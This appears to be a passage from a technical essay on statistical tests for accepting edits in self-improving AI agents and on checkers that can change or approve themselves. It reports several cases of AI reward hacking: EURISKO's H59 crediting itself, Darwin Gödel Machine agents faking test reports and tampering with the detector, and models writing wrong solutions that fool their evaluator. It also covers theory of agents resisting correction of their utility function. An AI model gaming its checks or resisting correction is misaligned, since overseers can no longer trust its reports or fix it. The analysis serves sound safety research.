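| Position of the test | Error allowed | Chance of detecting the improvement | Tasks needed to restore 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 73% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10th | 0.03% | 17% | 2.9 times as many |
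| 100th | 0.0003% | 2% | 4.7 times as many |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly, so a long run is practical if the evaluator can keep adding tasks. With a fixed-size benchmark, the system will miss most improvements late in the run.

### Tests that stay valid while results come in

Standard significance tests assume that the evaluator chose the number of tasks in advance. Checking a 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate to about 19 percent.

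An e-value avoids this problem by treating evidence as winnings in a betting game. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores every task where both succeed or both fail. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of money and, on each remaining task, bets half of the current amount on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these tasks on average, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the expected amount never rises above 1.

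Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the money reaches 20. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected final amount is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 is p, those cases contribute at least 20p to that expected amount, so p can be at most 1/20. The evaluator can look at the results after every task and accept the edit once the money reaches 20, and if the edit is useless, the chance of accepting it is at most 5 percent. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

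*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tried this e-value test on small language models whose prompts another model kept editing. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a looser rule that kept any edit with a higher score on 40 tasks accepted 3.4 edits per run, and 42 percent of those brought no gain on 120 fresh tasks. The e-value test accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, where no real improvement was available, the looser rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run and the e-value test accepted almost none.

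The planted improvement was very large, about 57 percentage points, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well. With a milder handicap, the e-value test gained 14 points and the looser rule gained 18, though 17 percent of the edits it accepted were harmful.

The size of the stake also limits which improvements the test can detect. Suppose the new version wins six of every ten disagreements. Staking half the money on each one turns 1 unit into 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71 after ten bets. The money tends to shrink, so the evaluator will usually reject this real improvement however many tasks there are. With half-stakes, the money tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63 percent of the disagreements. Staking a fifth would turn 1 unit into 1.22 after the same ten bets, so an evaluator looking for small improvements should stake a small fraction each time.

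ZayxShawn's 5 percent limit applies to each edit separately, so 200 useless edits could still produce about ten acceptances. To limit false acceptances across the whole run, the evaluator can combine the two methods and require the money to reach 1/αᵢ on test i.

### How many tasks, and how many runs

Suppose an edit raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 53 percent. An evaluator who gives the old and new versions different tasks needs about 4,360 tasks for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

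Running both versions on the same tasks removes the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. This helps more when the versions rarely disagree, meaning that one seldom succeeds where the other fails. If they disagree on 10 percent of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough. If they disagree on 20 percent, about 1,740 are needed. If they disagree on half, as they would if their results were unrelated, the number is back to 4,360. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is too few in all three cases.

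Small samples make many published gains hard to judge. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tested a self-modifying agent that accepts edits under a fixed error budget. With one language model, the agent with its full set of mechanisms solved four more of 52 programming tasks than a control did, and with another model it solved five more. Even if the agent solved every task that the control solved, chance alone would favor the agent on all four tasks where their results differed one time in 16, and on all five one time in 32.

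For a second-order change, each data point is a whole improvement run. With five pairs of runs, an evaluator might use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the five differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that favour the new improver. If the improvers are equally good, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns, and the new improver is ahead in all five pairs in only one of them. The smallest possible p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) is therefore 1/32 for a one-sided test and 1/16 for a two-sided test. With five pairs, the two-sided test can't reach significance at the 5 percent level, however large the differences are.

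Five unpaired runs of each version, the number used in the Hyperagents experiments, can give a smaller p-value. If every new run beats every old one, a one-sided rank test gives a p-value of 1/252. But with more runs, pairing may still be worthwhile if it removes a lot of noise.

A shrinking error budget increases the number of runs needed. The first test's allowance is 3.04 percent, just below the 1/32 chance of winning all five of five pairs by luck, so five pairs are too few even for that test. Even if the new improver wins every pair, it needs six pairs to pass the first test, 12 to pass the tenth and 19 to pass the hundredth.

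Adding tasks to the final test can't replace extra runs. Suppose the true quality of the final agents varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, and scoring each agent on 100 tasks adds an error of 5 points. The average of five runs then has a typical error of 4.2 points. Unlimited test tasks would reduce this only to 3.6, while ten runs with the original 100 tasks would reduce it to 3.0.

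### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, turned these methods into an acceptance rule called the Statistical Gödel Machine. It asks for statistical evidence where the original Gödel machine asked for a proof. The system runs the old and new versions with the same n random seeds, takes the difference in each pair, and computes a lower bound on the true average improvement:

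lower bound = average difference − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here a and b are the smallest and largest possible differences, and δ is the error probability allowed for this test. The system accepts the edit only if the bound is above zero. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true average is below the bound with probability at most δ. If the values of δ for all the tests add up to a chosen total, the chance of ever accepting a harmful edit is at most that total.

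This guarantee assumes that the differences are independent, come from the same distribution and lie between a and b, and that the evaluation procedure doesn't change.

The system can save its budget by first trying each edit on a few seeds, then testing only the promising ones on many fresh seeds. Only these confirmation tests use up the budget, so a long series of unpromising edits doesn't make later tests stricter.

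The experiments changed settings for training image classifiers, game-playing agents and a numerical optimizer. The proposals were preset or random, so no system wrote its own edits. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the rule rejected nine rounds of proposals and accepted one that raised accuracy from 56.05 to 61.56 percent over 30 pairs.

The formula doesn't support that acceptance. A difference in accuracy can be anywhere from −100 to 100 points. With 30 pairs, and the whole 10 percent error budget used on this one test, the formula subtracts 39 points, more than the measured gain of 5.5. The bound can be positive only if the range of possible differences is narrower than about 28 points. In a lunar-landing game, Wu and colleagues set a limit of 600 on the differences in reward, but some differences exceeded 1,300. They present the gains on both tasks as certified, but the formula's guarantee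 doesn't cover either.

On ImageNet-100, another image benchmark, one proposal gained 2.9 points in four short training runs and lost 4.0 points in 12 longer ones. The reversal could be due to luck or to the bias of short trials, since the short runs made 50 passes through the data and the longer ones made 120.

The Statistical Gödel Machine's version of the e-value rule also wrongly carries winnings from one edit to the next. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a good edit raises the money to 12 and is accepted. The next edit starts with 12, so the rule can accept it even if it lowers performance a little. Winnings from testing one edit are evidence only about that edit, so the money has to return to 1 before each new test.

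### Limiting the share of bad edits

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets a less strict goal. Its rule, TRUST, allows some bad edits but limits their expected share among the accepted ones. An edit counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance.

In the main experiments, the limit was 30 percent, the tolerance was 10 points and each run had 30 rounds. Dividing the budget equally gives each round 1 percentage point. The error allowed in a round is then 1 percent times one more than the number of edits already accepted. The money in the betting game therefore has to reach 100 if no edits have been accepted, 50 after one acceptance and 33 after two.

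The rule can become less strict as the system accepts more edits, because each mistake is then a smaller share of the total. After R accepted edits, one more bad edit makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final set, and the chance of accepting it is at most (R + 1) percent. Multiplying the two shows that each round adds at most 1 percentage point to the expected share of bad edits, or 30 percentage points over 30 rounds. A language model can assign more of the allowed chance of error to promising edits before they are tested, and the limit holds even if its judgement is poor.

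The researchers compared five rules on two question-answering benchmarks and a programming benchmark, using two language models and running each of the six benchmark-model combinations five times. The table shows averages across the six combinations. "Bad edits" are accepted edits that did not raise the score on 300 separate test tasks.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain, points | Bad edits among those accepted | Improving edits accepted |
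|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The Bernstein version of the Statistical Gödel Machine uses the measured variance in its lower bound. It and the other version accepted three edits in total across all their runs. We would expect so few from the formula, because an edit needs a measured gain of about 24 points to pass if 30 rounds share a 10 percent error budget equally and every round uses all 200 validation tasks.

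The loosest rule accepted almost as many bad edits as good ones and still finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST. In these runs, a few large improvements probably produced most of the gain, and most bad edits did little damage. But all the edits changed how an agent does its tasks, and an edit that damages an improver could do more lasting harm.

TRUST did much better in these tests than its guarantee requires. The guarantee would allow 30 percent of accepted edits to cause drops of 10 points or more each, and it does not limit edits that cause drops of 9. The guarantee also relies on a correction for reused validation tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out from the data how large that correction should be.

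Wu and colleagues defend the stricter goal by arguing that a single harmful edit can damage everything that follows. That is a good reason when nobody can undo the edit. If the system keeps its old versions and regularly retests them against the current one, it seems reasonable to limit only the share of bad edits in order to accept more good ones.

### How a reused test set leaks into the edits

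Each score reveals a little about the test set, even if the system never sees the tasks. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. A program submits 200 sheets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50, and answers each question by a majority vote of the kept sheets. The kept sheets average about 54 correct answers, and the vote combines their small advantages, so it will score about 80 percent on this test but still 50 percent on a new one. A system that keeps edits because they scored well can gradually inflate its score in the same way without getting better at the tasks, even if no one intends it.

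*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to limit the leak by controlling what the system learns from each query. The method compares an edit's score on the tasks used to develop it with its score on the hidden tasks. If the two roughly agree, the system receives only the development score, which reveals very little about the hidden tasks. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the system receives the hidden score with random noise added. The number of queries the method can answer accurately can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the number of times the two scores disagree can grow only about as fast as the square of that size.

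Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a step of 1 point, the best score can rise at most 100 times, so a long series of submissions reveals little about the test set. For k submissions and n test tasks, the error in the reported best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the system receives exact scores, as in the voting example, the error can grow like √(k/n).

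These worst-case guarantees need very large test sets. For 200 edits and 500 tasks, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about 28 points, even before multiplying by its constant factor. Although the theorems don't guarantee it, the same methods may work much better in practice, because few systems exploit their own test set as efficiently as the voting program does.

Some separation between the tasks is still much better than none. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own strategy notes and keeps a rewrite as its best version only if it scores higher on separate validation tasks. Without that check, the agent solved all the household tasks it had used to write its notes, then scored 33 points lower on the test. Another method, which updated its notes without such a check, did well on the household tasks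 but scored 0.14 on a simulated shopping benchmark, where the unmodified agent scored 0.43.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an agent with the check can't do worse than one that never changes, but this is certain only for scores on the validation tasks. If the validation set is small and the agent tries many rewrites, a lucky rewrite can replace a better version, as often happened under the loosest rule in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

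### Edits that enlarge what a system can learn

An edit can also make future scores less trustworthy by widening the range of rules a system can learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that accept every number above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. The cut-off can be set to accept or reject any single number, but no cut-off accepts 3 and rejects 5.

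For a family of dimension K, the gap between the measured and true error on n examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than about

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

up to a constant factor. This holds for every rule in the family at once, and for any source of examples. But if edits can raise K without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee learning.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all rules the system could ever reach has limited dimension. Limiting the dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A version with only one rule has dimension 0, but a system that can switch to any such version can reach every possible rule.

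They also show how a system could destroy its own guarantee by making edits that all look sensible. If its measure of success rewards greater capacity, and an edit that adds capacity without fitting the current data any worse is always available, the system will keep accepting such edits forever. The theorem depends on this explicit reward for capacity. A system without one could still cross the boundary, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

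Their rule accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside a family of limited dimension, which the designer fixes before seeing the validation data, and lowers the measured error by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin. Since each measurement can be wrong by at most ε, each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. The number of accepted edits is therefore limited, because the error can't fall below the lowest level possible in the family. The system can reuse the validation set for any number of edits, because the bound ε already covers every version in the family.

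In a small experiment, a learner with this rule finished with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that kept adding capacity. But the rule is very demanding for larger systems. With 10,000 validation tasks, δ at 5 percent and the constant factor set to 1, it requires a measured gain of about 7 points for a family of dimension 10 and 63 points for a family of dimension 1,000. An agent that can rewrite 1,000 characters of its code, at 8 bits each, has a dimension of at most 8,000. At that maximum, it would take about 13 million tasks to bring the required gain down to 5 points.

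Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often learn much better than such worst-case bounds suggest. The result identifies when a guarantee is impossible, but learning may still succeed in those cases. The protection lasts only if the system can't edit the acceptance rule, or if every edit to that rule keeps the same limit.

### What validation costs

Testing edits can use more tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes) than doing the work they are meant to improve. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that six methods used on a series of programming and command-line tasks. In three methods that searched for and validated edits, validation took 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the tokens used for self-improvement. On one series of 89 tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its old programs and 182 million to do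 the tasks.

A much simpler method kept one page of notes, revised it after failures and never validated the revisions. It matched or beat the accuracy of the three methods while using 65.6 to 71.0 percent fewer tokens in total. The reduction in tokens is clear, but the differences in accuracy are often small. In one comparison, the simple method scored 78.7 percent and the best of the three scored 77.5 percent, a difference of one task out of 89.

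Zhang and colleagues used validation sets of only two to four recent tasks in most of these methods. Four tasks can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/16, so the methods used a lot of resources to get very weak evidence. The task series were also short, and some reset after 15 tasks, which left little time for the benefits of a good edit to outweigh the resources spent on it. It would be better to test less often, on more tasks, and only when the system will use the edit for a long time. Edits that take few resources and are reversible may need no validation.

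### When the score itself is wrong

All these rules test whether an edit really raised the score, not whether the score measures the right thing. The reviewing program accepted 20 papers out of 100 before an edit made it more lenient, and 40 afterward. If the lenient reviewer accepts the same 20 papers and 20 more, the two reviewers disagree on 20 papers, and all 20 count as wins for the edit. Staking half each time turns 1 unit into about 3,325, which is enough to pass even the tenth test in a 5 percent shrinking budget, where the threshold is about 3,290. Reviewing more papers would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong edit.

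## How a changed checker can approve itself

When an edit changes the checker, scores from before and after the edit can't be compared directly. If a reviewing program passes more papers after an edit, the totals can't show whether the papers improved or the reviewer became more lenient. Asking the edited reviewer to confirm its own decisions doesn't help, because any checker that always gives the same verdict on the same case will agree with itself, however bad its verdicts are.

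A change in the checker can also hide real progress. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose scores came from a changing group of reviewers. The agent had improved, but this became clear only after the scores were adjusted for who had given them.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes running both versions of the checker on the same frozen set of candidates, so that any difference in the scores must come from the checkers. This is a partial solution because it shows which decisions changed, but we need independent evidence about the candidates to tell whether they changed for the better.

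### How a laxer checker dilutes progress

Suppose 10 percent of the edits that an improver proposes are good. The old checker accepts 90 percent of the good edits and 5 percent of the bad ones. An edit then replaces it with a laxer checker, which accepts 95 percent of the good edits and 30 percent of the bad ones. For every 1,000 proposals, the results are:

| | Old checker | Laxer checker |
|---|---|---|
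| Good edits accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Bad edits accepted, out of 900 | 45 | 270 |
| Total accepted | 135 (13.5%) | 365 (36.5%) |
| Share of accepted edits that are good | 67% | 26% |

A system that counts accepted edits as progress would record 2.7 times as much progress under the laxer checker as under the old one, although it gained only five more good edits. If a good edit adds 1 point to the system's true performance and a bad edit subtracts half a point, then 1,000 proposals produce a net gain of 67.5 points under the old checker and a net loss of 40 under the laxer one. The laxer checker accepts 225 extra bad edits along with the five extra good ones, so it is better only if a bad edit subtracts less than about 0.02 points.

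The loosened checker may also approve edits that loosen it further. If edits to the checker pass at the same rates as other edits, a bad one is now six times as likely to pass.

### EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Lenat (1983) reports an early case in *EURISKO*. The program gave each of its concepts and rules of thumb a "worth" of up to 1,000, which it adjusted according to how useful the item had been. For example, it lowered the worth of one concept from 500 to 400 after spending time on unproductive analogies. A rule could also inspect and change other rules and records.

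One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't at first see why. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could change any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify. The program also wrote a rule that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that rule was one of the first it deleted.

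A similar problem appeared about four decades later in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped build the system, explains that its agents sometimes reported running tests that they had never run. The researchers created a score to detect these false reports and asked the system to raise the score. Many of the resulting edits addressed the fault, but some raised the score by interfering with the detection and left the fault in place. One of these edits earned a perfect score. The researchers had explicitly told the system not to interfere with the detection, and they caught it because the system keeps a record of every change.

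H59 and these edits could change the evidence that the scoring formula used, so they didn't have to rewrite the formula itself. Preventing a system from editing a checker's code is therefore not enough if the system can still edit the code that produces the checker's inputs.

### Language models that grade their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the checker changes by design. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers then trained the model to favour answers like the highest-scoring one over answers like the lowest. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

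The researchers measured progress with an outside judge, GPT-4. It preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 percent of the time after the initial training, 15.4 percent after one self-rewarding round and 20.4 percent after two. Because the judge stayed the same, these figures are comparable, and they are good evidence that the model improved on the qualities GPT-4 rewards. The model did not improve on tasks such as mathematics and logical reasoning.

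*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the method by training the judge as well. The same model served as a "meta-judge", which compared two of its own judgements of an answer and picked the more accurate one. The researchers then trained the model to produce judgements like the ones it had picked. After four rounds with Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Self-rewarding training without the meta-judge reached 35.5 percent.

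The judge also began to give higher scores. The meta-judge picked the judgement with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. All the answers in this test came from the original model, so the rise was due entirely to changes in the judge. The meta-judge also became more likely to pick whichever judgement came first. When the two scores were equal, it did so 48 percent of the time in the first round and 88 percent in the second.

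This drift did limited harm because the training used only the order of the answers to each prompt, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. A fixed pass mark would have been much more vulnerable to the drift. With a mark of 4.5, the average answer would have failed under the original judge and passed two rounds later. Even rankings become less reliable as scores approach the maximum, because the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones. The researchers also report this problem, and they trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

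Later work found other ways for such training to fail. According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the chosen and rejected answers become so similar that the model has almost no difference to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that kept training on its own evaluations long after its accuracy had stopped rising. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator would accept. Including known answers for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

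A more capable judge may also be harder to mislead. In *RLSR* (2025), small models serving as judges were soon fooled by deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o resisted them. The researchers suggest that judges may improve faster than methods of misleading them, but only for formal reasoning, where it is easier to define a correct answer.

### What happens when the judge stays frozen

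These failures don't show how much of the harm comes from the judge's original mistakes and how much from letting the judge change. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the two with a control in which the judge stayed frozen. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers and used GPT-5 as the reference for both the answers and the model's verdicts on them.

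At the start, the model's verdicts matched the reference 84.8 percent of the time. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training raised this to 91.1 percent and answer quality from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. So a judge that changes along with the model can become more accurate.

The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts. Answer quality still rose by 0.3 points over three rounds when the initial match was 80.6 percent, but fell by 13.3 points when it was 72.1 percent. In the control, the model had the same first round and then continued with a frozen judge. The table shows how much further quality fell after that first round.

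| Initial match with the reference | Judge changes with the model | Judge frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

Most of the harm therefore came from feedback. Training on wrong verdicts made the model a worse judge, so its next verdicts did more damage. The exact level at which this starts is less certain, because it was different for a smaller model and naturally occurring mistakes may have different effects from the ones the researchers added.

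### Present and future standards

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an ideal agent would choose to change its own standard of success. In the paper's model, the standard is a utility function u, which gives a value from 0 to 1 to what has happened so far. At each step t, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function u_(t+1) that it will use from the next step on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later values count for less.

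The researchers define three agents, which differ in how they value a choice. Here h_k is the history up to step k.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have by then. It maximises the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k), summed over all steps k from t onward.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function throughout, maximising the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k). But it predicts the future as if it would go on choosing actions in the same way whatever it edits.
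- A realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but its predictions take into account how the edit will change its later actions.

A hypothetical chess-playing agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 scores an average of 0.6 per step. It discovers that it can replace its scoring function with one that gives everything a value of 1. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would score only 0.1 per step by the original function.

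| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of installing the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The 1.5 is 0.6 for the current step, which the agent still plays well, plus a discounted total of 0.9 for all later steps.

Everitt and colleagues prove general results for three kinds of agent. For a hedonistic agent, installing a function that always returns 1 is optimal, because it gives the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ). An ignorant agent is indifferent to such edits and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal way of choosing actions, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original function, at least in the situations that actually arise. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain.

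An acceptance rule that scores a new version with that version's own checker makes the same mistake as the hedonistic agent. Standard reinforcement learning is also at risk. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent that maximises the reward it observes may benefit from altering its reward function. The realistic agent predicts what each option would lead to and scores the results with its current reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

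The guarantee for realistic agents holds only if the agent always makes the best choice and knows which of its actions would modify it and what would follow. Its utility function and its predictions about the world must also not depend directly on the modifications. The theorem covers only the utility function, not its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, which is close to what H59 did.

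Even a small departure from perfect choice can undo the guarantee. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. When such an agent makes its first choice, it discounts a loss of L at step t to γ^(t−1) · L. It may therefore accept an edit that causes a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67.

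By contrast, an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. These are worst cases that assume no human corrects the agent. But they mean that a system with imperfect judgement can't rely on its present standard alone to prevent bad changes.

### Why the old checker cannot settle the matter

Judging every change by the present standard also protects any mistakes in that standard. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers got the original utility function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist.

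The same problem arises with the checkers from the earlier example. Suppose an edit produces a better checker, which accepts 99 percent of the good edits and 1 percent of the bad ones. It accepts 108 of every 1,000 proposals, and 92 percent of those are good. The old checker accepted 135, so a system that measures progress by counting accepted edits would record a 20 percent fall.

Letting the old checker grade its possible replacements is no better. In the table below, each replacement differs from the old checker on as few decisions as its error rates allow. The checker in the last row keeps all the old checker's mistakes and adds 55 new ones.

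| Replacement | Correct decisions | Agreement with the old checker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the old checker | 94.5% | 100% |
| Laxer checker | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Better checker | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Perfect checker | 100% | 94.5% |
| Old checker with 55 new mistakes | 89.0% | 94.5% |

Grading new checkers by their agreement with the old one would expose the laxer checker, but it would also rank an exact copy of the old checker above a perfect one, because every correction counts as a disagreement. Requiring only 94 percent agreement would admit the perfect checker, but also the one with 55 new mistakes. Such a limit restricts how much a checker can change in one step but doesn't ensure that the change is an improvement. If the system compares each new checker only with its predecessor, ten steps that each change 5 percent of the decisions could change up to half of them.

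Keeping the first checker forever also has drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues argue that a frozen judge limits a model to what the judge learned from its original human data. Iacob and colleagues add that a fixed test can become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between agents, and that its biases can still be exploited. An unchanged checker can also fail if the improver can predict its decisions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for automatic checkers that always reach a decision, by constructing a program that behaves well if the checker rejects it and badly if the checker accepts it.

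For these reasons, some designers already let their checkers change. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) lists several examples. MagicGUI-RMS, which judges the actions of agents that operate graphical interfaces, retrains its judge on cases where the judge disagreed with a general-purpose evaluator. Another system, LIT, revises its criteria for video quality using records from production.

Developers can easily overestimate a revised checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time on a small sample, but it matched only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set.

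An evaluator who trusts the old checker will reject some real corrections, and one who trusts the new checker may accept its mistakes as improvements. Comparing the two checkers reveals 55 disagreements, but the evaluator needs evidence that neither checker produced to tell which are corrections and which are new errors.

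## Testing a new checker against fixed evidence

An anchor is a fixed set of cases with known answers that came from neither the old checker nor the new one. The cases might be papers with recorded acceptance decisions, proofs graded by people, or code patches that passed or failed their tests. Testing against an anchor can therefore distinguish the perfect checker in the earlier example from the one with 55 new mistakes, even though both agreed with the old checker equally often.

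### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a checker

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, the system whose checkers can change, uses an anchor to decide every replacement. Iacob and colleagues built it on the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, including the rule that credits an agent with its descendants' results. Checkpoints divide the run into epochs, and a replacement has four steps:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes a copy of the current checker. That copy grades all the work in the epoch that needs a checker.
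2. The search continues. Some edits produce new versions of the checker, which become challengers, and the system tests them on the anchor.
3. At the next checkpoint, the system calculates a cautious lower bound on the anchor score of the current checker and of each challenger. The highest bound wins, and a tie keeps the current checker.
4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every result that depended on the old checker and recalculates the totals.

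Each result includes a list of the checkers that affected it, which makes the last step possible. Results from ordinary software tests stay, as do the papers, proofs and patches themselves, which the new checker can grade again.

The anchor for paper reviewing was 100 conference submissions, half accepted and half rejected. The improver could read results only from a separate training set, so it never saw which anchor cases a checker got wrong. But the system reused the anchor at every checkpoint, which makes it less reliable over time, as with any reused test set. The researchers kept a third set for the final measurements.

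For code review on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the anchor paired a correct patch with an incorrect one for each task, both written by language models. The researchers picked incorrect patches that were nearly right, passing 91 percent of the tests on average. A reviewer that missed subtle faults could have scored well if the incorrect patches had all been obviously wrong.

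### The lower bound at work

For a checker with s correct and f incorrect verdicts, the system uses the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f as the bound. A checker with few results has a wide distribution and therefore a low bound. The table compares a current checker with three possible challengers.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Measured accuracy | Lower bound |
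|---|---|---|---|
| Current checker | 160 of 200 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Challenger A | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Challenger A after ten more cases | 27 of 30 | 90% | 0.77 |
| Challenger B | 170 of 200 | 85% | 0.80 |

Challenger A loses at first, despite its higher measured accuracy, because 20 cases are weak evidence. It would win with the same accuracy on 30 cases. Challenger B wins even though its measured accuracy is lower than A's, because it has been tested on many more cases.

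The bound doesn't correct for the number of challengers. Suppose the current checker has a true accuracy of 80 percent and the record in the table. Ten challengers with a true accuracy of 78 percent each take 100 tests. Any challenger that gets at least 83 right will have a higher bound than the current checker, and each has about a 14 percent chance of doing so. If their errors are independent, at least one of these slightly worse checkers will qualify about three times in four.

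### Why a replacement can't do much damage

In that example, the bad replacement lowers true accuracy by only 2 points. Iacob and colleagues prove a general limit on such losses. Let Q(e) be the score that checker e would get if it judged the whole anchor, and let b(e) be the system's estimate of that score. Assume that every estimate is within η of the true value. The new checker won because b(new) ≥ b(old), so

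Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The first step allows for the new checker's estimate being too high by up to η, and the last step allows for the old checker's estimate being too low by up to η. If every estimate is off by at most 3 points, a replacement can lower the anchor score by at most 6 points.

These losses don't accumulate over many replacements if earlier checkers stay in the competition. By the same argument, every winner is then within 2η of the best checker in the field, which still includes the first one. The DeepSWE run replaced its reviewer 11 times but used only eight different reviewers, so some displaced reviewers returned.

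The theorem guarantees little for checkers that have taken few tests. The estimated scores are lower bounds, which are deliberately low. If challenger A's true score is 90 percent, its first estimate of 0.73 is 17 points too low, and η must be at least 0.17. If every checker judges the whole anchor and the system compares the exact scores, η is zero and each replacement raises the anchor score. An anchor of 100 equally weighted cases then allows at most 100 replacements.

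Even an exact score measures performance only on the anchor's own cases. A checker that gets 84 of 100 right could easily be no better on new cases than one that gets 80 right.

### Keeping the cost of re-scoring down

After a replacement, the new checker may have to judge old work again, so frequent replacements can use up the budget. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations and placed checkpoints at powers of two. If every checkpoint led to the re-scoring of all earlier results, the total would be

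1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383.

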